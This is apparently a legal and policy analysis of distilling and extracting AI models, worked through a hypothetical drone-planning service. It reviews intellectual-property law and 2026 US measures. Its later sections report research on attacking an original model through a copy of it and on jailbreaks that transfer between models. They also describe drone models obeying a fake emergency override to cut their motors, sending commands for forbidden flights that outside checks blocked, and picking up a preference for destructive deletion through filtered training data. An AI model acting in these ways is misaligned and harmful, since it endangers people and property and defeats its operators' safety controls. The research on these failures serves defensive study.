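Some users publish their model's answers as datasets. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that anyone may then train on these datasets, even to build a competitor. On his reading, OpenAI gives the user ownership of the output, so the user can release it under an open licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, and OpenAI's restrictions do not bind others who use the data. Hartford writes as a practitioner, and no court has endorsed his reading.

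The wording of the 2025 business agreement gives him some support. It defines "Output" as what the service returns for the customer's own input, and excludes responses generated for other users. Read literally, the ban on competing models covers answers the customer requested but not a dataset that someone else posted. Whoever posted the dataset is in a weaker position, particularly if they made it to help a competitor.

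For planners, the contents of the dataset matter as much as the contract. Some of the drone programs on public code sites were written by language models, often without a label. A model trained on them learns general patterns from many models, and the team training it isn't trying to copy any particular one. But a published set of 20,000 missions from one planning service, each paired with the drone's state, would train as good a copy as the same pairs collected in secret. The provider would lose just as much, even though the person who downloaded the set had deceived nobody.

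### An onboard fallback for lost links

Suppose the farm operator keeps every plan it receives and uses them to train a small model that takes over when the link fails. The operator has one legitimate account, flies every mission it requests, and does not want to sell anything. At ten flights a day, it would save 3,650 plans a year, and within a year and a half it would have as many examples as Izzo and colleagues used for their behaviour-tree planner. The provider's records would show no unusual queries.

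The operator's access and purpose are both consistent with permitted distillation, but the operator may not have permission. An onboard planner for the farm's own drone hardly competes with a general chatbot, but it might count as duplicating a specialised planning service, which terms like Anthropic's would prohibit even for private use. If the terms do prohibit it, building this fallback planner is extraction by the definition used here, although it has little in common with a campaign run through thousands of false accounts. I think a provider that sells to drone operators should license this use explicitly, because losing the link is an ordinary event in flight and its customers have to prepare for it.

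The operator can also give the fallback a simpler task. A drone without a link may only need to choose between hovering, landing and returning home. A model that sorts the drone's situation into those three categories resembles the classifiers that OpenAI permits. Simple rules about battery and distance could supply the correct labels without any planner.

OpenAI's exception lasts only while the customer keeps the classifier to itself. If the operator sold the fallback to a neighbouring farm, the exception would no longer cover the model, even with its weights unchanged.

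### The charge of double standards

Critics of the US providers complain that these companies built their models from other people's work without asking, and that everyone distils. On the first complaint, Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement concerned more than seven million pirated books, that music publishers are suing the company for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, and that OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Some of these claims remain unproven.

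The providers' terms are also asymmetric, though this has received less attention. OpenAI may train on the conversations of individual ChatGPT users unless they opt out, and Google uses the content of its free developer services in most countries to improve its products, but those users may not train a competing model on the answers. The objection to this asymmetry is weaker for business customers, since Anthropic does not train on their content and OpenAI does so only with their agreement.

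In a 2023 submission to the US Copyright Office, quoted by Computer Weekly, Anthropic defended its own training by arguing that a model analyses statistical relationships between words, and that this "does not prevent the sale of the original works". A distiller could use the first half of that argument unchanged, but the second half would be harder to use because a successful copy of Claude may well prevent sales of Claude. Many authors say the same about chatbots and their books, so this distinction between Anthropic's training and distillation depends on how well Anthropic can answer them.

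Anthropic told a court that it could not license enough text to train a large model "at any price". A distiller needs a licence from only one company, so asking is easier, but a direct competitor can expect a refusal.

Distillation is common practice, but that alone does not justify extraction. Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models, and nobody disputes this. The US company Thinking Machines is a better example for the critics. According to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, it generated early training data for its Inkling model with other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot has published the weights of K2.5, so the legitimacy of that use depends on its licence. The example refutes the view that training on a rival's outputs is wrong in itself, but it does not justify using false accounts to obtain them.

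The providers reply that the campaigns against them relied on concealment. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that Chinese companies had used networks of unauthorised resellers to evade its controls, and it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. If the accounts of false identities are accurate, this reply is sound wherever the providers got their training data, because customers can still deceive a company that pirated books. The judge in a copyright case against Anthropic made a similar distinction in June 2025, when he held that training on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

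SCSP, which is sympathetic to the providers, acknowledges that the factual basis is still the providers' own evidence. It also points out that a customer who reaches a model through a relay may simply want access and may not be distilling the model. Concealment can't justify restrictions on customers who conceal nothing, such as a drone team that trains openly from a single account.

For those customers, Anthropic argues instead that a model trained on Claude's outputs lacks Claude's safety measures and that Anthropic can't see how people use it. Both points are plausible, but they apply equally to the non-competing tools that Anthropic permits, and to any open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The rule depends more on whether a model competes with Anthropic than on how dangerous it is. Protecting an investment is a legitimate reason for such a rule, and the providers would do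 better to give that reason.

The loss of safeguards is serious for drones and depends little on whether the distillation was permitted. Without a plan checker, a licensed onboard planner could direct a drone into a no-fly zone as easily as an unlicensed planner could.

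## Which intellectual-property rights protect drone control behaviour

A provider can't sue over distillation alone. It must identify something it owns that the copier took, or show that the copier broke a promise or lied to get access. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which considers copyright, trade secrets and contract, says that much depends on how the copier reached the provider's model and what limits governed that access.

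A planning service contains at least six things that a provider might claim. A substitute trained on query-response pairs takes only some of them.

| What the provider may claim | Does the substitute take it? | Most plausible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, training produces new ones | Trade secret |
| System prompt | Only if the attacker also extracts it | Trade secret, perhaps copyright |
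| Function library | The function names, not the code behind them | Copyright in the code |
| Mission data | Only the missions the attacker invented or bought | Contract, often in the customer's favour |
| Individual plans | Yes, as training data | Contract |
| General behaviour | Yes, as far as the training succeeds | Contract, occasionally a patent |

### Copyright in plans and code

Under US copyright law, only a human can be an author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture made by Stephen Thaler's software, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear his appeal. The US Copyright Office took the same view in a report of 29 January 2025. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2025), the Office found existing law adequate for AI output. The Office also found that a prompt alone usually gives the user too little control to count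 as the author. A person can still hold copyright in text they wrote that remains recognisable in the output, or in their creative arrangement of the output.

On that view, the eight-line field plan probably has no author. The farm operator typed one sentence, and the provider's engineers never saw the field. The provider's best argument concerns text its engineers wrote, such as explanatory comments in the worked examples, if the model repeats that text word for word.

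*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* concerned a legal search tool that Ross trained on material derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions, which human editors had written. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair-use defence, partly because the tool competed with Thomson Reuters' own, and Ross appealed. If a drone planner returns only function calls, its provider has no comparable human-written text to sue over.

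Even a plan written by a person might get little copyright protection, because the US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation". Courts filter out such elements before they compare two programs. Flying 10 m clear of a no-fly zone is a method, and there are few ways to write `fly_to(200, 60, 20)`. Relaxing the human-authorship rule would therefore help drone providers much less than providers whose models write stories.

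A copyright claim over the function names would also be weak. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java declarations was fair use, without deciding whether copyright covered them. A substitute for the farm planner would reuse only ten names. Copyright does protect the code behind `fly_to`, but a customer who receives only plans never sees that code.

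Henderson and Lemley (2024) suggest in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that courts could regard model weights as purely functional and therefore outside copyright. A provider could instead argue that the student model is an unauthorised derivative of the teacher. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the law firm Fenwick expects that argument to meet "significant legal challenges". Philipp (2026) likewise concludes in *From Prompt to Clone* that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing US law.

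European law leads to much the same result. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright protects neither the functionality of a program nor its programming language. The EU has a separate database right, but it protects investment in collecting existing data rather than in creating new data. A planner creates its plans, so an archive of them would probably not qualify.

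### Trade secrets and mass querying

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights on a guarded server easily meet these conditions, and a hidden system prompt probably does too.

A planner's behaviour is harder to fit into the definition of a trade secret. Every customer sees how the planner routes a drone around a no-fly zone, and providers often assign the output to the customer without asking them to keep it confidential. A 10 m margin that appears in every plan is therefore not secret. The provider would have to claim something that only thousands of plans reveal, such as how the margin changes with altitude, battery charge and field size.

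It would then have to show that the attacker obtained this knowledge by improper means. The Act lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means, and expressly excludes reverse engineering. EU Directive 2016/943 similarly permits the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is publicly available or lawfully in the tester's possession. The directive's recitals allow contracts to restrict reverse engineering, except where other laws limit such contracts.

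*Compulife v. Newman*, a case about life-insurance quotes, is the best answer to an attacker who calls 20,000 queries a form of testing. Compulife let website visitors look up premiums one at a time. The defendants hired a hacker, whose program requested a quote for every combination of personal details in two US postcodes and saved more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking quotes on this scale could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. In 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation.

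The hacker's method resembles sending the farm planner a grid of fields, altitudes and battery levels. But Compulife's quotes came from a stored database, so the hacker's program copied pieces of the secret itself. A planner generates its answers on request, and 20,000 answers are a sample of its behaviour. A court could reasonably treat learning from that sample as reverse engineering, though no ruling on a language model appears to settle the point.

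The provider has a stronger case against an attacker who used deception than against one who only sent many queries. The Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means, which covers an attacker who invents 50 farms to get past a ban on competitors. A rival that subscribes once under its own name has not misrepresented itself. It may have promised not to train a model on the answers, but that is different from promising to keep them secret.

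Extracting the system prompt makes for a more conventional case, because the prompt is a specific text that the provider tried to hide. OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, brought such a claim against its rival Pathway Medical in 2025, alleging that Pathway had used a doctor's credentials to gain access and then tricked the chatbot into revealing its instructions.

### Patents on control methods

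A patent can cover a method regardless of the code that implements it, and the owner doesn't have to prove copying. A substitute that performs every step of the patented method infringes even if its maker didn't know about the target planner. In April 2023 a Texas jury awarded the aircraft manufacturer Textron about $279 million against DJI for infringing two patents on automatic flight control.

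Valid patents on a planner's behaviour are hard to get, however. US courts reject patents on abstract ideas carried out by computer, and in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) an appeals court applied this to patents that merely use established machine learning on a new kind of data. A patent on using a language model to plan farm surveys would probably fail. A patent on a specific way of steering an aircraft has a better chance, because it covers control of a physical machine. Guan notes in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that a patent must also explain the invention well enough for others to carry it out. That may be impossible when the behaviour emerged from training and the provider can't state the rule behind it.

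A provider that sells plans for several years before discovering a clever pattern in them will usually be too late to patent it. US law allows only one year between an inventor's disclosure and the patent application, and European law generally allows no such period.

### Contract

Providers therefore depend heavily on their terms of service, which typically forbid customers from training competing models on the answers. Henderson and Lemley doubt that these bans are enforceable. When they wrote in 2024, model developers had responded to breaches only by suspending accounts, and none had sought damages or a court order.

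The main legal difficulty is preemption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims, and US appeals courts disagree about when that applies to a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone directory, although it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. In 2022 a court in New York rejected a claim against Google by the lyrics website Genius, whose terms barred visitors from copying its transcriptions for commercial use. Genius did not own the copyright in the songs, and the court treated its contract claim as a copyright claim.

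A ban on training resembles both cases. It is a promise between two companies, like the directory licence, and it restricts the use of material in which the provider has no copyright, like the lyrics. The provider's best argument is that the customer promised not to train a rival planner, which is narrower than a promise not to copy plans. However, Henderson and Lemley think terms aimed at competitors may be harder to enforce than terms aimed at harmful uses, because antitrust law and related doctrines may also block them.

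Someone who trains a model on published or resold plans may never have accepted the provider's terms. The provider could sue a buyer who persuaded a customer to break those terms, but it would have to prove that the buyer knew about them.

The dispute between SAS and World Programming may be the closest precedent for a copied planner. World Programming, a British company, held licences for a learning edition of SAS's statistics software. It studied how the software behaved and wrote a program that ran customers' SAS scripts with the same results, without access to the source code. English courts found this lawful because EU software law lets a licensee observe and test a program and voids contract terms that say otherwise. In the United States, SAS lost its copyright claim but won on breach of licence and fraud. In 2017, an appeals court upheld damages of about $79 million, three times the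 jury's award, under a North Carolina statute on unfair trade practices.

An American drone provider might be able to win substantial damages for copied behaviour without owning the behaviour. The European position is a less reliable guide for hosted planners, because the EU rule protects people who have a right to use a copy of a program, and the customer of a hosted planner has no copy.

### The return-at-30% rule

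A rival's substitute might turn back at 30% battery and read the battery only at the corners, as the target's plan does, but share no code with that plan. The provider can't claim the 30% threshold, because the operator asked for it. The choice to check at the corners came from the planner.

- **Copyright** fails. The rule is a method, and the substitute expresses it in different code.
- **Trade secrets** fail for this rule alone, because anyone who reads the plan can see it. A claim over the planner's wider behaviour could survive if the rival used false identities.
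- **Patents** fail unless the provider has a patent on something more specific. Drones have returned home on a low battery for more than a decade.
- **Contract** survives against a rival that accepted the terms and trained on the answers, subject to the doubts about preemption.

If the rival had read a single plan and typed the rule into its own software, even the contract claim would be doubtful, because a ban on training a model would not clearly cover copying by hand.

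### Proving that a planner is a copy

A provider that sues over a trade secret must first say what the secret is. US courts expect a reasonably precise description, and "the way our planner behaves" would be too vague. The provider of a language model may find this unusually hard, because nobody wrote the planner's rule about checking at corners and the provider's engineers may not know that the planner follows it. To identify such rules, they would have to study their own product much as an attacker does.

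Access is easier to prove, at least against a customer with an account, because the provider's logs record each customer's requests. A customer who had requested 20,000 surveys of imaginary fields would have difficulty claiming that the requests were for farming.

Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because planners built on the same general model may well inherit the same habits. Suppose 5% of independently built planners check the battery only at corners, 10% keep a margin of exactly 10 m and 20% fly the field anticlockwise. If these habits were unrelated, only one independent planner in 1,000 would share all three. If a common model made planners likely to have all three, a match would be weak evidence of copying. Shared mistakes are more persuasive than shared good practice, but planners can inherit those from a common model too.

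Statistical tests may help show that one model was trained on another's output. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained two groups of small models, one on a teacher's reasoning traces and the other only on reference answers. They measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and compared its score with those of the two groups. In a preliminary study with one teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, which means it would also flag about two of every 100 models that weren't distilled. A planner trained on plans without reasoning traces would be a different case from the one tested. The examiner also normally needs the suspect's token probabilities, which a rival won't hand over voluntarily. Providers can also plant a watermark, which is a hidden signature. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in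 *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, could detect their watermark in student models with almost no false alarms.

The best evidence would be the rival's training files. American courts can order a defendant to produce them once the provider has made a plausible case. If the files contained the provider's own plans, arguments about margins and corners would hardly matter. But a rival in a country that doesn't cooperate with such orders may never produce them.

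### Damages and court orders

A US court can order a copier to stop using a stolen trade secret. It can also award the owner's losses plus any of the copier's profit not already counted in those losses, or a reasonable royalty, and for wilful and malicious conduct it can add up to twice that amount. The Act covers conduct abroad if an act in the United States furthered the theft, and queries to an American server might count. The EU directive allows courts to order the recall or destruction of goods whose functioning "significantly benefits" from an unlawfully taken secret, which might include a substitute planner.

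Contract damages normally compensate for lost business. If the farm service charges each customer $2,000 a year, keeps 60% of that as margin and loses 50 customers to the copy for two years, its loss is $2,000 × 0.6 × 50 × 2 = $120,000. That is far more than the $320 the attacker paid for queries, but it might not cover the cost of a contested lawsuit. Small providers may therefore get little from rights that are useful to SAS or OpenAI.

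A court order may also come too late to remove the copy from drones already in use. The appeals court in the SAS case refused to order World Programming to stop selling its software. A drone with an onboard planner can plan without a link, so it can keep flying even after its supplier has lost in court.

### US measures of 2026

The US government has so far relied on intelligence-sharing, warnings and the threat of sanctions. On 23 April, the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence with US companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, according to The Next Web. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS,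 called for further policy with specific accountability mechanisms.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships are meant to help protect America's "most cutting-edge AI technologies", including from "malicious distillation attacks", and may involve joint exercises and help with vetting staff. Fury's developer might benefit from such a partnership, but a farm-survey service seems an unlikely candidate. By its own terms, the memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so a provider can't sue under it.

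The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced on 15 April, would require the State Department to identify foreign attackers and publish their names. The Commerce Department and other agencies would then decide whether to put later offenders on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The president could also freeze the attackers' American assets.

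As introduced, the bill defines a model extraction attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet one of these conditions:

1. It gets around technical, contractual or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
3. It breaks terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

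Officials could infer the purpose of queries from their volume and pattern, their focus on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, or timing that matches the development of another model. A provider would look for the same signs in its own logs.

The third condition would let the government punish a breach of terms whether or not a court would enforce them. The bill's "entities of concern" include Chinese and Russian companies and any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack on an American-owned model. Read literally, that covers a Canadian farmer who trains an onboard fallback in breach of the provider's terms. An American company that copies the same planner for sale would not be covered unless a foreign company of concern controlled it. LawAI argues that policy should focus on illegitimate access instead, and the farmer's case supports that view.

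The bill protects models whose weights the owner keeps private, so its definition would exclude a planning service that consists of a hidden prompt and an unmodified open-weight model. The bill also gives providers no right to sue for damages.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Another bill, introduced on 22 October, would have the standards agency NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill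 Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Its standards would be voluntary.

The executive branch has tied its threats to intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" when covert distillation crosses "the line into IP theft". The same month, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against IP theft but regarded distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Both governments thus leave open when distillation becomes IP theft, and existing law doesn't clearly settle it. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the Chinese companies of violating terms of use, which is easier to support than a claim of copyright infringement.

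By mid-October, no Chinese developer of open-weight models had been added to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report by two House committees whose recommendations include a call to "impose costs on illicit extraction".

### Export controls

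The main entry for civilian drones in US export rules covers those that can fly beyond the operator's sight and stay up for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off in gusts of about 46 km/h. The rules also cover software specially designed to operate these drones. A planner for a small farm drone with 25 minutes of battery would fall outside this entry, while one written for a long-endurance survey aircraft might fall within it. Stricter rules apply to military systems such as Fury.

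Export-control rules govern the transfer of controlled software and technical information to other countries, and they are poorly suited to the copying of a planner's behaviour. The attacker receives only plans, not the planner's software, and a route around a field is hardly the sort of technical information the rules cover. Plans from a military planner might be covered, because thousands of them could reveal how the system coordinates several aircraft. The provider would then be the exporter. An attacker who lied about its location might be liable for causing the violation, but the provider would still have to explain why it sent the plans.

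If the attacker trains the substitute abroad, the US could try to control it as a foreign-made "direct product" of American software or technology. The Commerce Department has used such rules mainly against chips made with American tools. They appear to be untested on models trained on a planner's answers, and a court would have to decide whether training a model on a program's output counts as producing the model directly with that program.

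Controls on computing hardware are more concrete, but they do little to stop someone from copying a drone planner. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule may slow the training of large general models, but Li and colleagues needed less than six hours on four GPUs to train models that copied another model's coding skills. An attacker could find that much computing power almost anywhere.

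## How a copied planner could be misused or fail in flight

Someone with a working copy of the farm planner can run it as often as they like, and the provider sees none of the requests. They could search the copy for weaknesses, use it to predict the original's flights, or fly drones with it. No published study is known to have done any of this with a copied drone planner. The evidence comes from copies of other models and from drones that fly with uncopied models.

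| Risk | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| An input that misleads the copy also misleads the target planner | Demonstrated on other models |
| The copy predicts where the target's drones will fly | Inferred |
| The copy flies without the provider's safeguards | Inferred, although simulated drone flights show how much planners can depend on them |
| The copy inherits the target's faults | Demonstrated on other models |

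The 96-paper review by Gong and colleagues has no attack category that covers extraction, even among those aimed at the model itself, and no title in its reference list mentions it. Gong and colleagues describe their selection as representative rather than exhaustive, and their sample search terms include "backdoor" and "membership inference" but not "extraction" or "stealing", so they could have missed an isolated study.

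### Probing the copy for weaknesses in the original

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker can use a copy of a model to develop attacks on the original. They used 6,400 queries to train a substitute for a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by MetaMind, then made small changes to images until the substitute misread them. MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24% of the changed images. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded for 96.19% and 88.94% of the images.

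The substitute for MetaMind's model classified only about 81% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the original. A rough copy can thus be good enough for finding weaknesses, even if it is too inaccurate to use as a product. Its main advantage over a hosted model, which returns only outputs, is that the attacker holds its weights and can calculate which small change to an input shifts the output most.

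Attacks developed on a copy have transferred less well to language models. In *Model Leeching* (2023), Lewis Birch and colleagues spent $50 on queries to copy GPT-3.5 Turbo's ability to answer questions about short passages. The copy gave exactly the same answer as the original 73% of the time. Developing misleading passages on the copy raised their success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo by 11%. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old. In the experiment on text-davinci-003 described earlier, only 9.5% of the rewritten programs reliably misled the original.

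More recent studies suggest that transfer depends on how similar the models are. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open models that accept images. Images that made one model break its safety rules almost never worked on another, unless the two were closely related, for example as two stages of the same training run. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), Rico Angell, Jannik Brinkmann and He He compared 20 open-weight models and found that attacks transferred more often between models that processed harmless requests in similar ways. Transfer also increased when they distilled one model into another using only harmless requests.

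The distillation result is the most relevant to extraction. It suggests that training a substitute on 20,000 ordinary farm surveys, none of them suspicious, could make it more useful for practicing attacks on the original. But the result comes from chat models and requests for forbidden text, and a drone planner fails in other ways, such as by leaving half the field unfilmed.

Some work has studied transfer attacks on robots, though not from extracted copies as far as the review shows. Gong and colleagues list two studies, on robots and self-driving vehicles, in which printed patches misled models whose weights the attacker didn't have. They rate both attacks as highly effective in the studies' own tests.

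An attacker may not need a copy. Of the eight misleading-text attacks in the review's table, seven needed only the ability to send inputs and read outputs, and one of those seven worked on a commercially sold robot. With a copy, though, the attacker can test 10,000 inputs in private and send the target only the ten that look most promising, so the provider's logs would contain ten odd requests instead of thousands. If each of the ten had a 9.5% chance of working on the target, independently of the others, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time (1 − 0.905¹⁰).

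A misled planner's plan must still pass the plan checker. The checker would reject a route through the no-fly zone but accept one that skips the northern edge of the field, because skipping the edge breaks no fixed rule.

### Predicting a drone's route

An opponent might want to know where a patrol drone will fly, how it avoids obstacles and when it turns back. A copied planner would then be useful because it behaves like the original, and a planner that performs better could be less useful for predicting what the drone will do.

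Suppose the farm drone starts its survey at 48% battery and uses one percentage point every 20 m. The target's code reads the battery only at corners. At (150, 100), after 350 m, the reading is 30.5%, so the drone continues west along the northern edge. It reaches the next corner, (0, 100), with 23% left and only then heads home.

A substitute that reads the battery every 20 m would turn the drone back at (130, 100), with 29.5% left, and send it diagonally across the field. This substitute is the more accurate planner because it follows the operator's instruction more closely, but when the real drone reaches the north-west corner, the substitute's predicted position is about 84 m away. A substitute that has learned the target's flaw predicts the turn correctly.

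*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* shows that models with equal success rates can fly very differently. Eleven model configurations each flew ten simulated missions that called for a hover of about ten seconds. All 110 flights passed because the test checked altitude and landing but not hover time. Median hover time ranged from 1.9 to 18.1 seconds across models, and only 26 flights came within two seconds of the requested time. The choice of flight software made almost no difference to hover time, with medians of 8.25 and 8.43 seconds.

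Hover times varied because the models had no clock and no command for waiting. They waited by requesting the drone's status, so a hover lasted as long as those requests took. A copy can therefore predict the wrong hover time even if it writes exactly the same text as the target. If the target makes four requests at 2.5 seconds each, its drone hovers for 10 seconds. A copy on a faster computer, at 0.5 seconds per request, would predict 2 seconds.

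Return behaviour may not come from the model either. DroneServer, the server in that study, can supervise a long mission without input from the model, sending the drone home at 25% battery and landing it at 10%. With this rule added to the farm example, the real drone would turn back at (40, 100), which neither substitute predicts. The opponent would also have to learn the server's rules, perhaps from the manual or by watching flights.

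A copy that matches the target planner on ordinary missions may still differ from it on rare ones. Suppose the copy matches the target on 990 of 1,000 test missions, and another aircraft crosses the route in ten of them. The ten mismatches could be those ten encounters, which may be the only ones the opponent cares about. Even if the copy matched the target in all ten, its mismatch rate for such encounters could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 encounters without a mismatch. The attacker can deliberately request rare situations, but only those they think of and the service lets them describe.

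Research on other robots gives some support to the idea that someone could predict a drone's behaviour from a copied planner. Gong and colleagues cite work by Christie and colleagues on robot policies tuned to one user. Anyone who can run such a policy can work out the user's preferences from what the robot does. A copied planner tuned to one security company might similarly reveal how that company likes to patrol.

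The opponent would still need the day's inputs, including the operator's request, the starting point and the battery charge. Watching a few flights could be cheaper than sending 20,000 queries and would also show the effects of the server and the wind. The review also cites studies that inferred robots' movements from the timing and size of their encrypted messages. A copy is more useful for situations in which nobody has observed the drone, but the copy's predictions are also hardest to check in those situations.

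### Flying without the provider's safeguards

The provider of a hosted planner can check who opens an account, keep records of requests and suspend a customer who plans illegal flights. It can't do any of this for a copy running on someone else's computer. This part of the risk is clear without an experiment.

Refusals are different because they come partly from the model, so a copy can learn them if the attacker keeps them in the training data. But training can also weaken the refusals the substitute started with. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's caution by training it on only ten harmful examples. Harmless training data also weakened it, but less.

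Rules about altitude and no-fly zones are often enforced outside the model. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a drone system in which a language model writes the whole mission in one pass, as a list of commands. A separate safety layer checks every movement command before it reaches the flight controller. If a requested altitude is out of range, the layer changes it to the nearest permitted value. If a command would take the drone outside a set area around its takeoff point, the layer cancels the command and reports the failure, and the model may then write a new plan.

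This design affects what an attacker can record. Suppose the operator asks for 200 m and the limit is 120 m. The model may write 200 m in the plan, and the safety layer lowers it to 120 m only during the flight. A copy trained on the written plans learns to write 200 m. If the service corrected plans before returning them, the attacker would record 120 m instead.

PEACE describes a design but does not show how well it works. Uysal and colleagues tested it in simulation with 108 instructions, eight of them deliberately unsafe. They call the results preliminary and report no success rates.

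*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* describes DroneServer, which treats the language model as an "untrusted commander" and checks every command for permission, altitude, speed and location. In 110 simulated trials, the operator told the model to fly a drone to a point 50 km away, far outside the permitted area. The model declined in 48 trials. In the other 62, it sent a command and the server blocked it each time, so no drone left the area.

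A perfect copy of those models would reproduce both the 48 refusals and the 62 attempts, but it wouldn't include the software that protected against the attempts. The server also blocked out-of-area commands to real drones in a netted outdoor cage, so the dependence on outside software isn't limited to simulation.

Another test gave the models a fake emergency override that told them to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 m and erase the flight logs. Grok 4.20 cut the motors in all ten trials with reasoning switched off, but refused every time with it switched on. This is only one pair of configurations, so it doesn't establish a general rule. But attackers often capture only final plans, because providers withhold reasoning traces. A substitute that learns to write plans without reasoning first could refuse fewer dangerous commands than the target, even if the dataset contains every refusal.

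The outside checks also had weaknesses. DroneServer asks the model to confirm dangerous commands by repeating a code, but some models that kept trying completed this step and cut the simulated drone's motors. Only the fixed limits on altitude, speed and area held in every trial. In a separate test, all 29 attacks ended as the server's builders intended, but the builders had also written the attacks.

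Fixed limits are fairly easy to rebuild. DroneServer's code is public, and its checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds to each command. A copier who wants safe flights can put a new plan checker around the substitute, but the details are easy to get wrong. The software library that DroneServer is built on documents battery charge as a fraction between 0 and 1, but one version of the ArduPilot flight software returned 77.0 for a battery at 77%. A rule that sends the drone home at 0.25 would never have taken effect. Five times during development, confusion between ways of measuring height also turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. A copier who starts from scratch may discover such errors only in flight.

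Someone who intends to misuse the drone will leave the checker out. The flight controller may have its own geofence, but the operator can switch that off.

### Faults that pass through filtered data

Some faults are easy to copy because they are plainly visible in the training data. Even if an attacker discarded every failed farm survey, thousands of successful ones would still show the drone checking its battery only at corners.

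A study from April 2026 suggests that faults can also pass through data from which they seem to be absent. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested this with models that manage files and user accounts. They built on earlier work by Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025), who found that a student model can pick up its teacher's preferences from unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. The experiment had four steps:

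1. The researchers trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer, until it strongly preferred deletion.
2. The teacher wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files or writing reports.
3. A filter discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "purge", or that named a destructive tool.
4. A student trained only on the remaining plans, then faced 100 new tasks in which both deletion and a milder action, such as archiving, were plausible.

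The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B as both teacher and student. Two control students had teachers without the preference for deletion. One of these teachers had trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, had trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one. The researchers also built a multi-step test in which the model could look up information before acting and its commands took effect.

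| Model | Chose a destructive action first, single step | Chose a destructive action first, several steps | Destroyed something by the end, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

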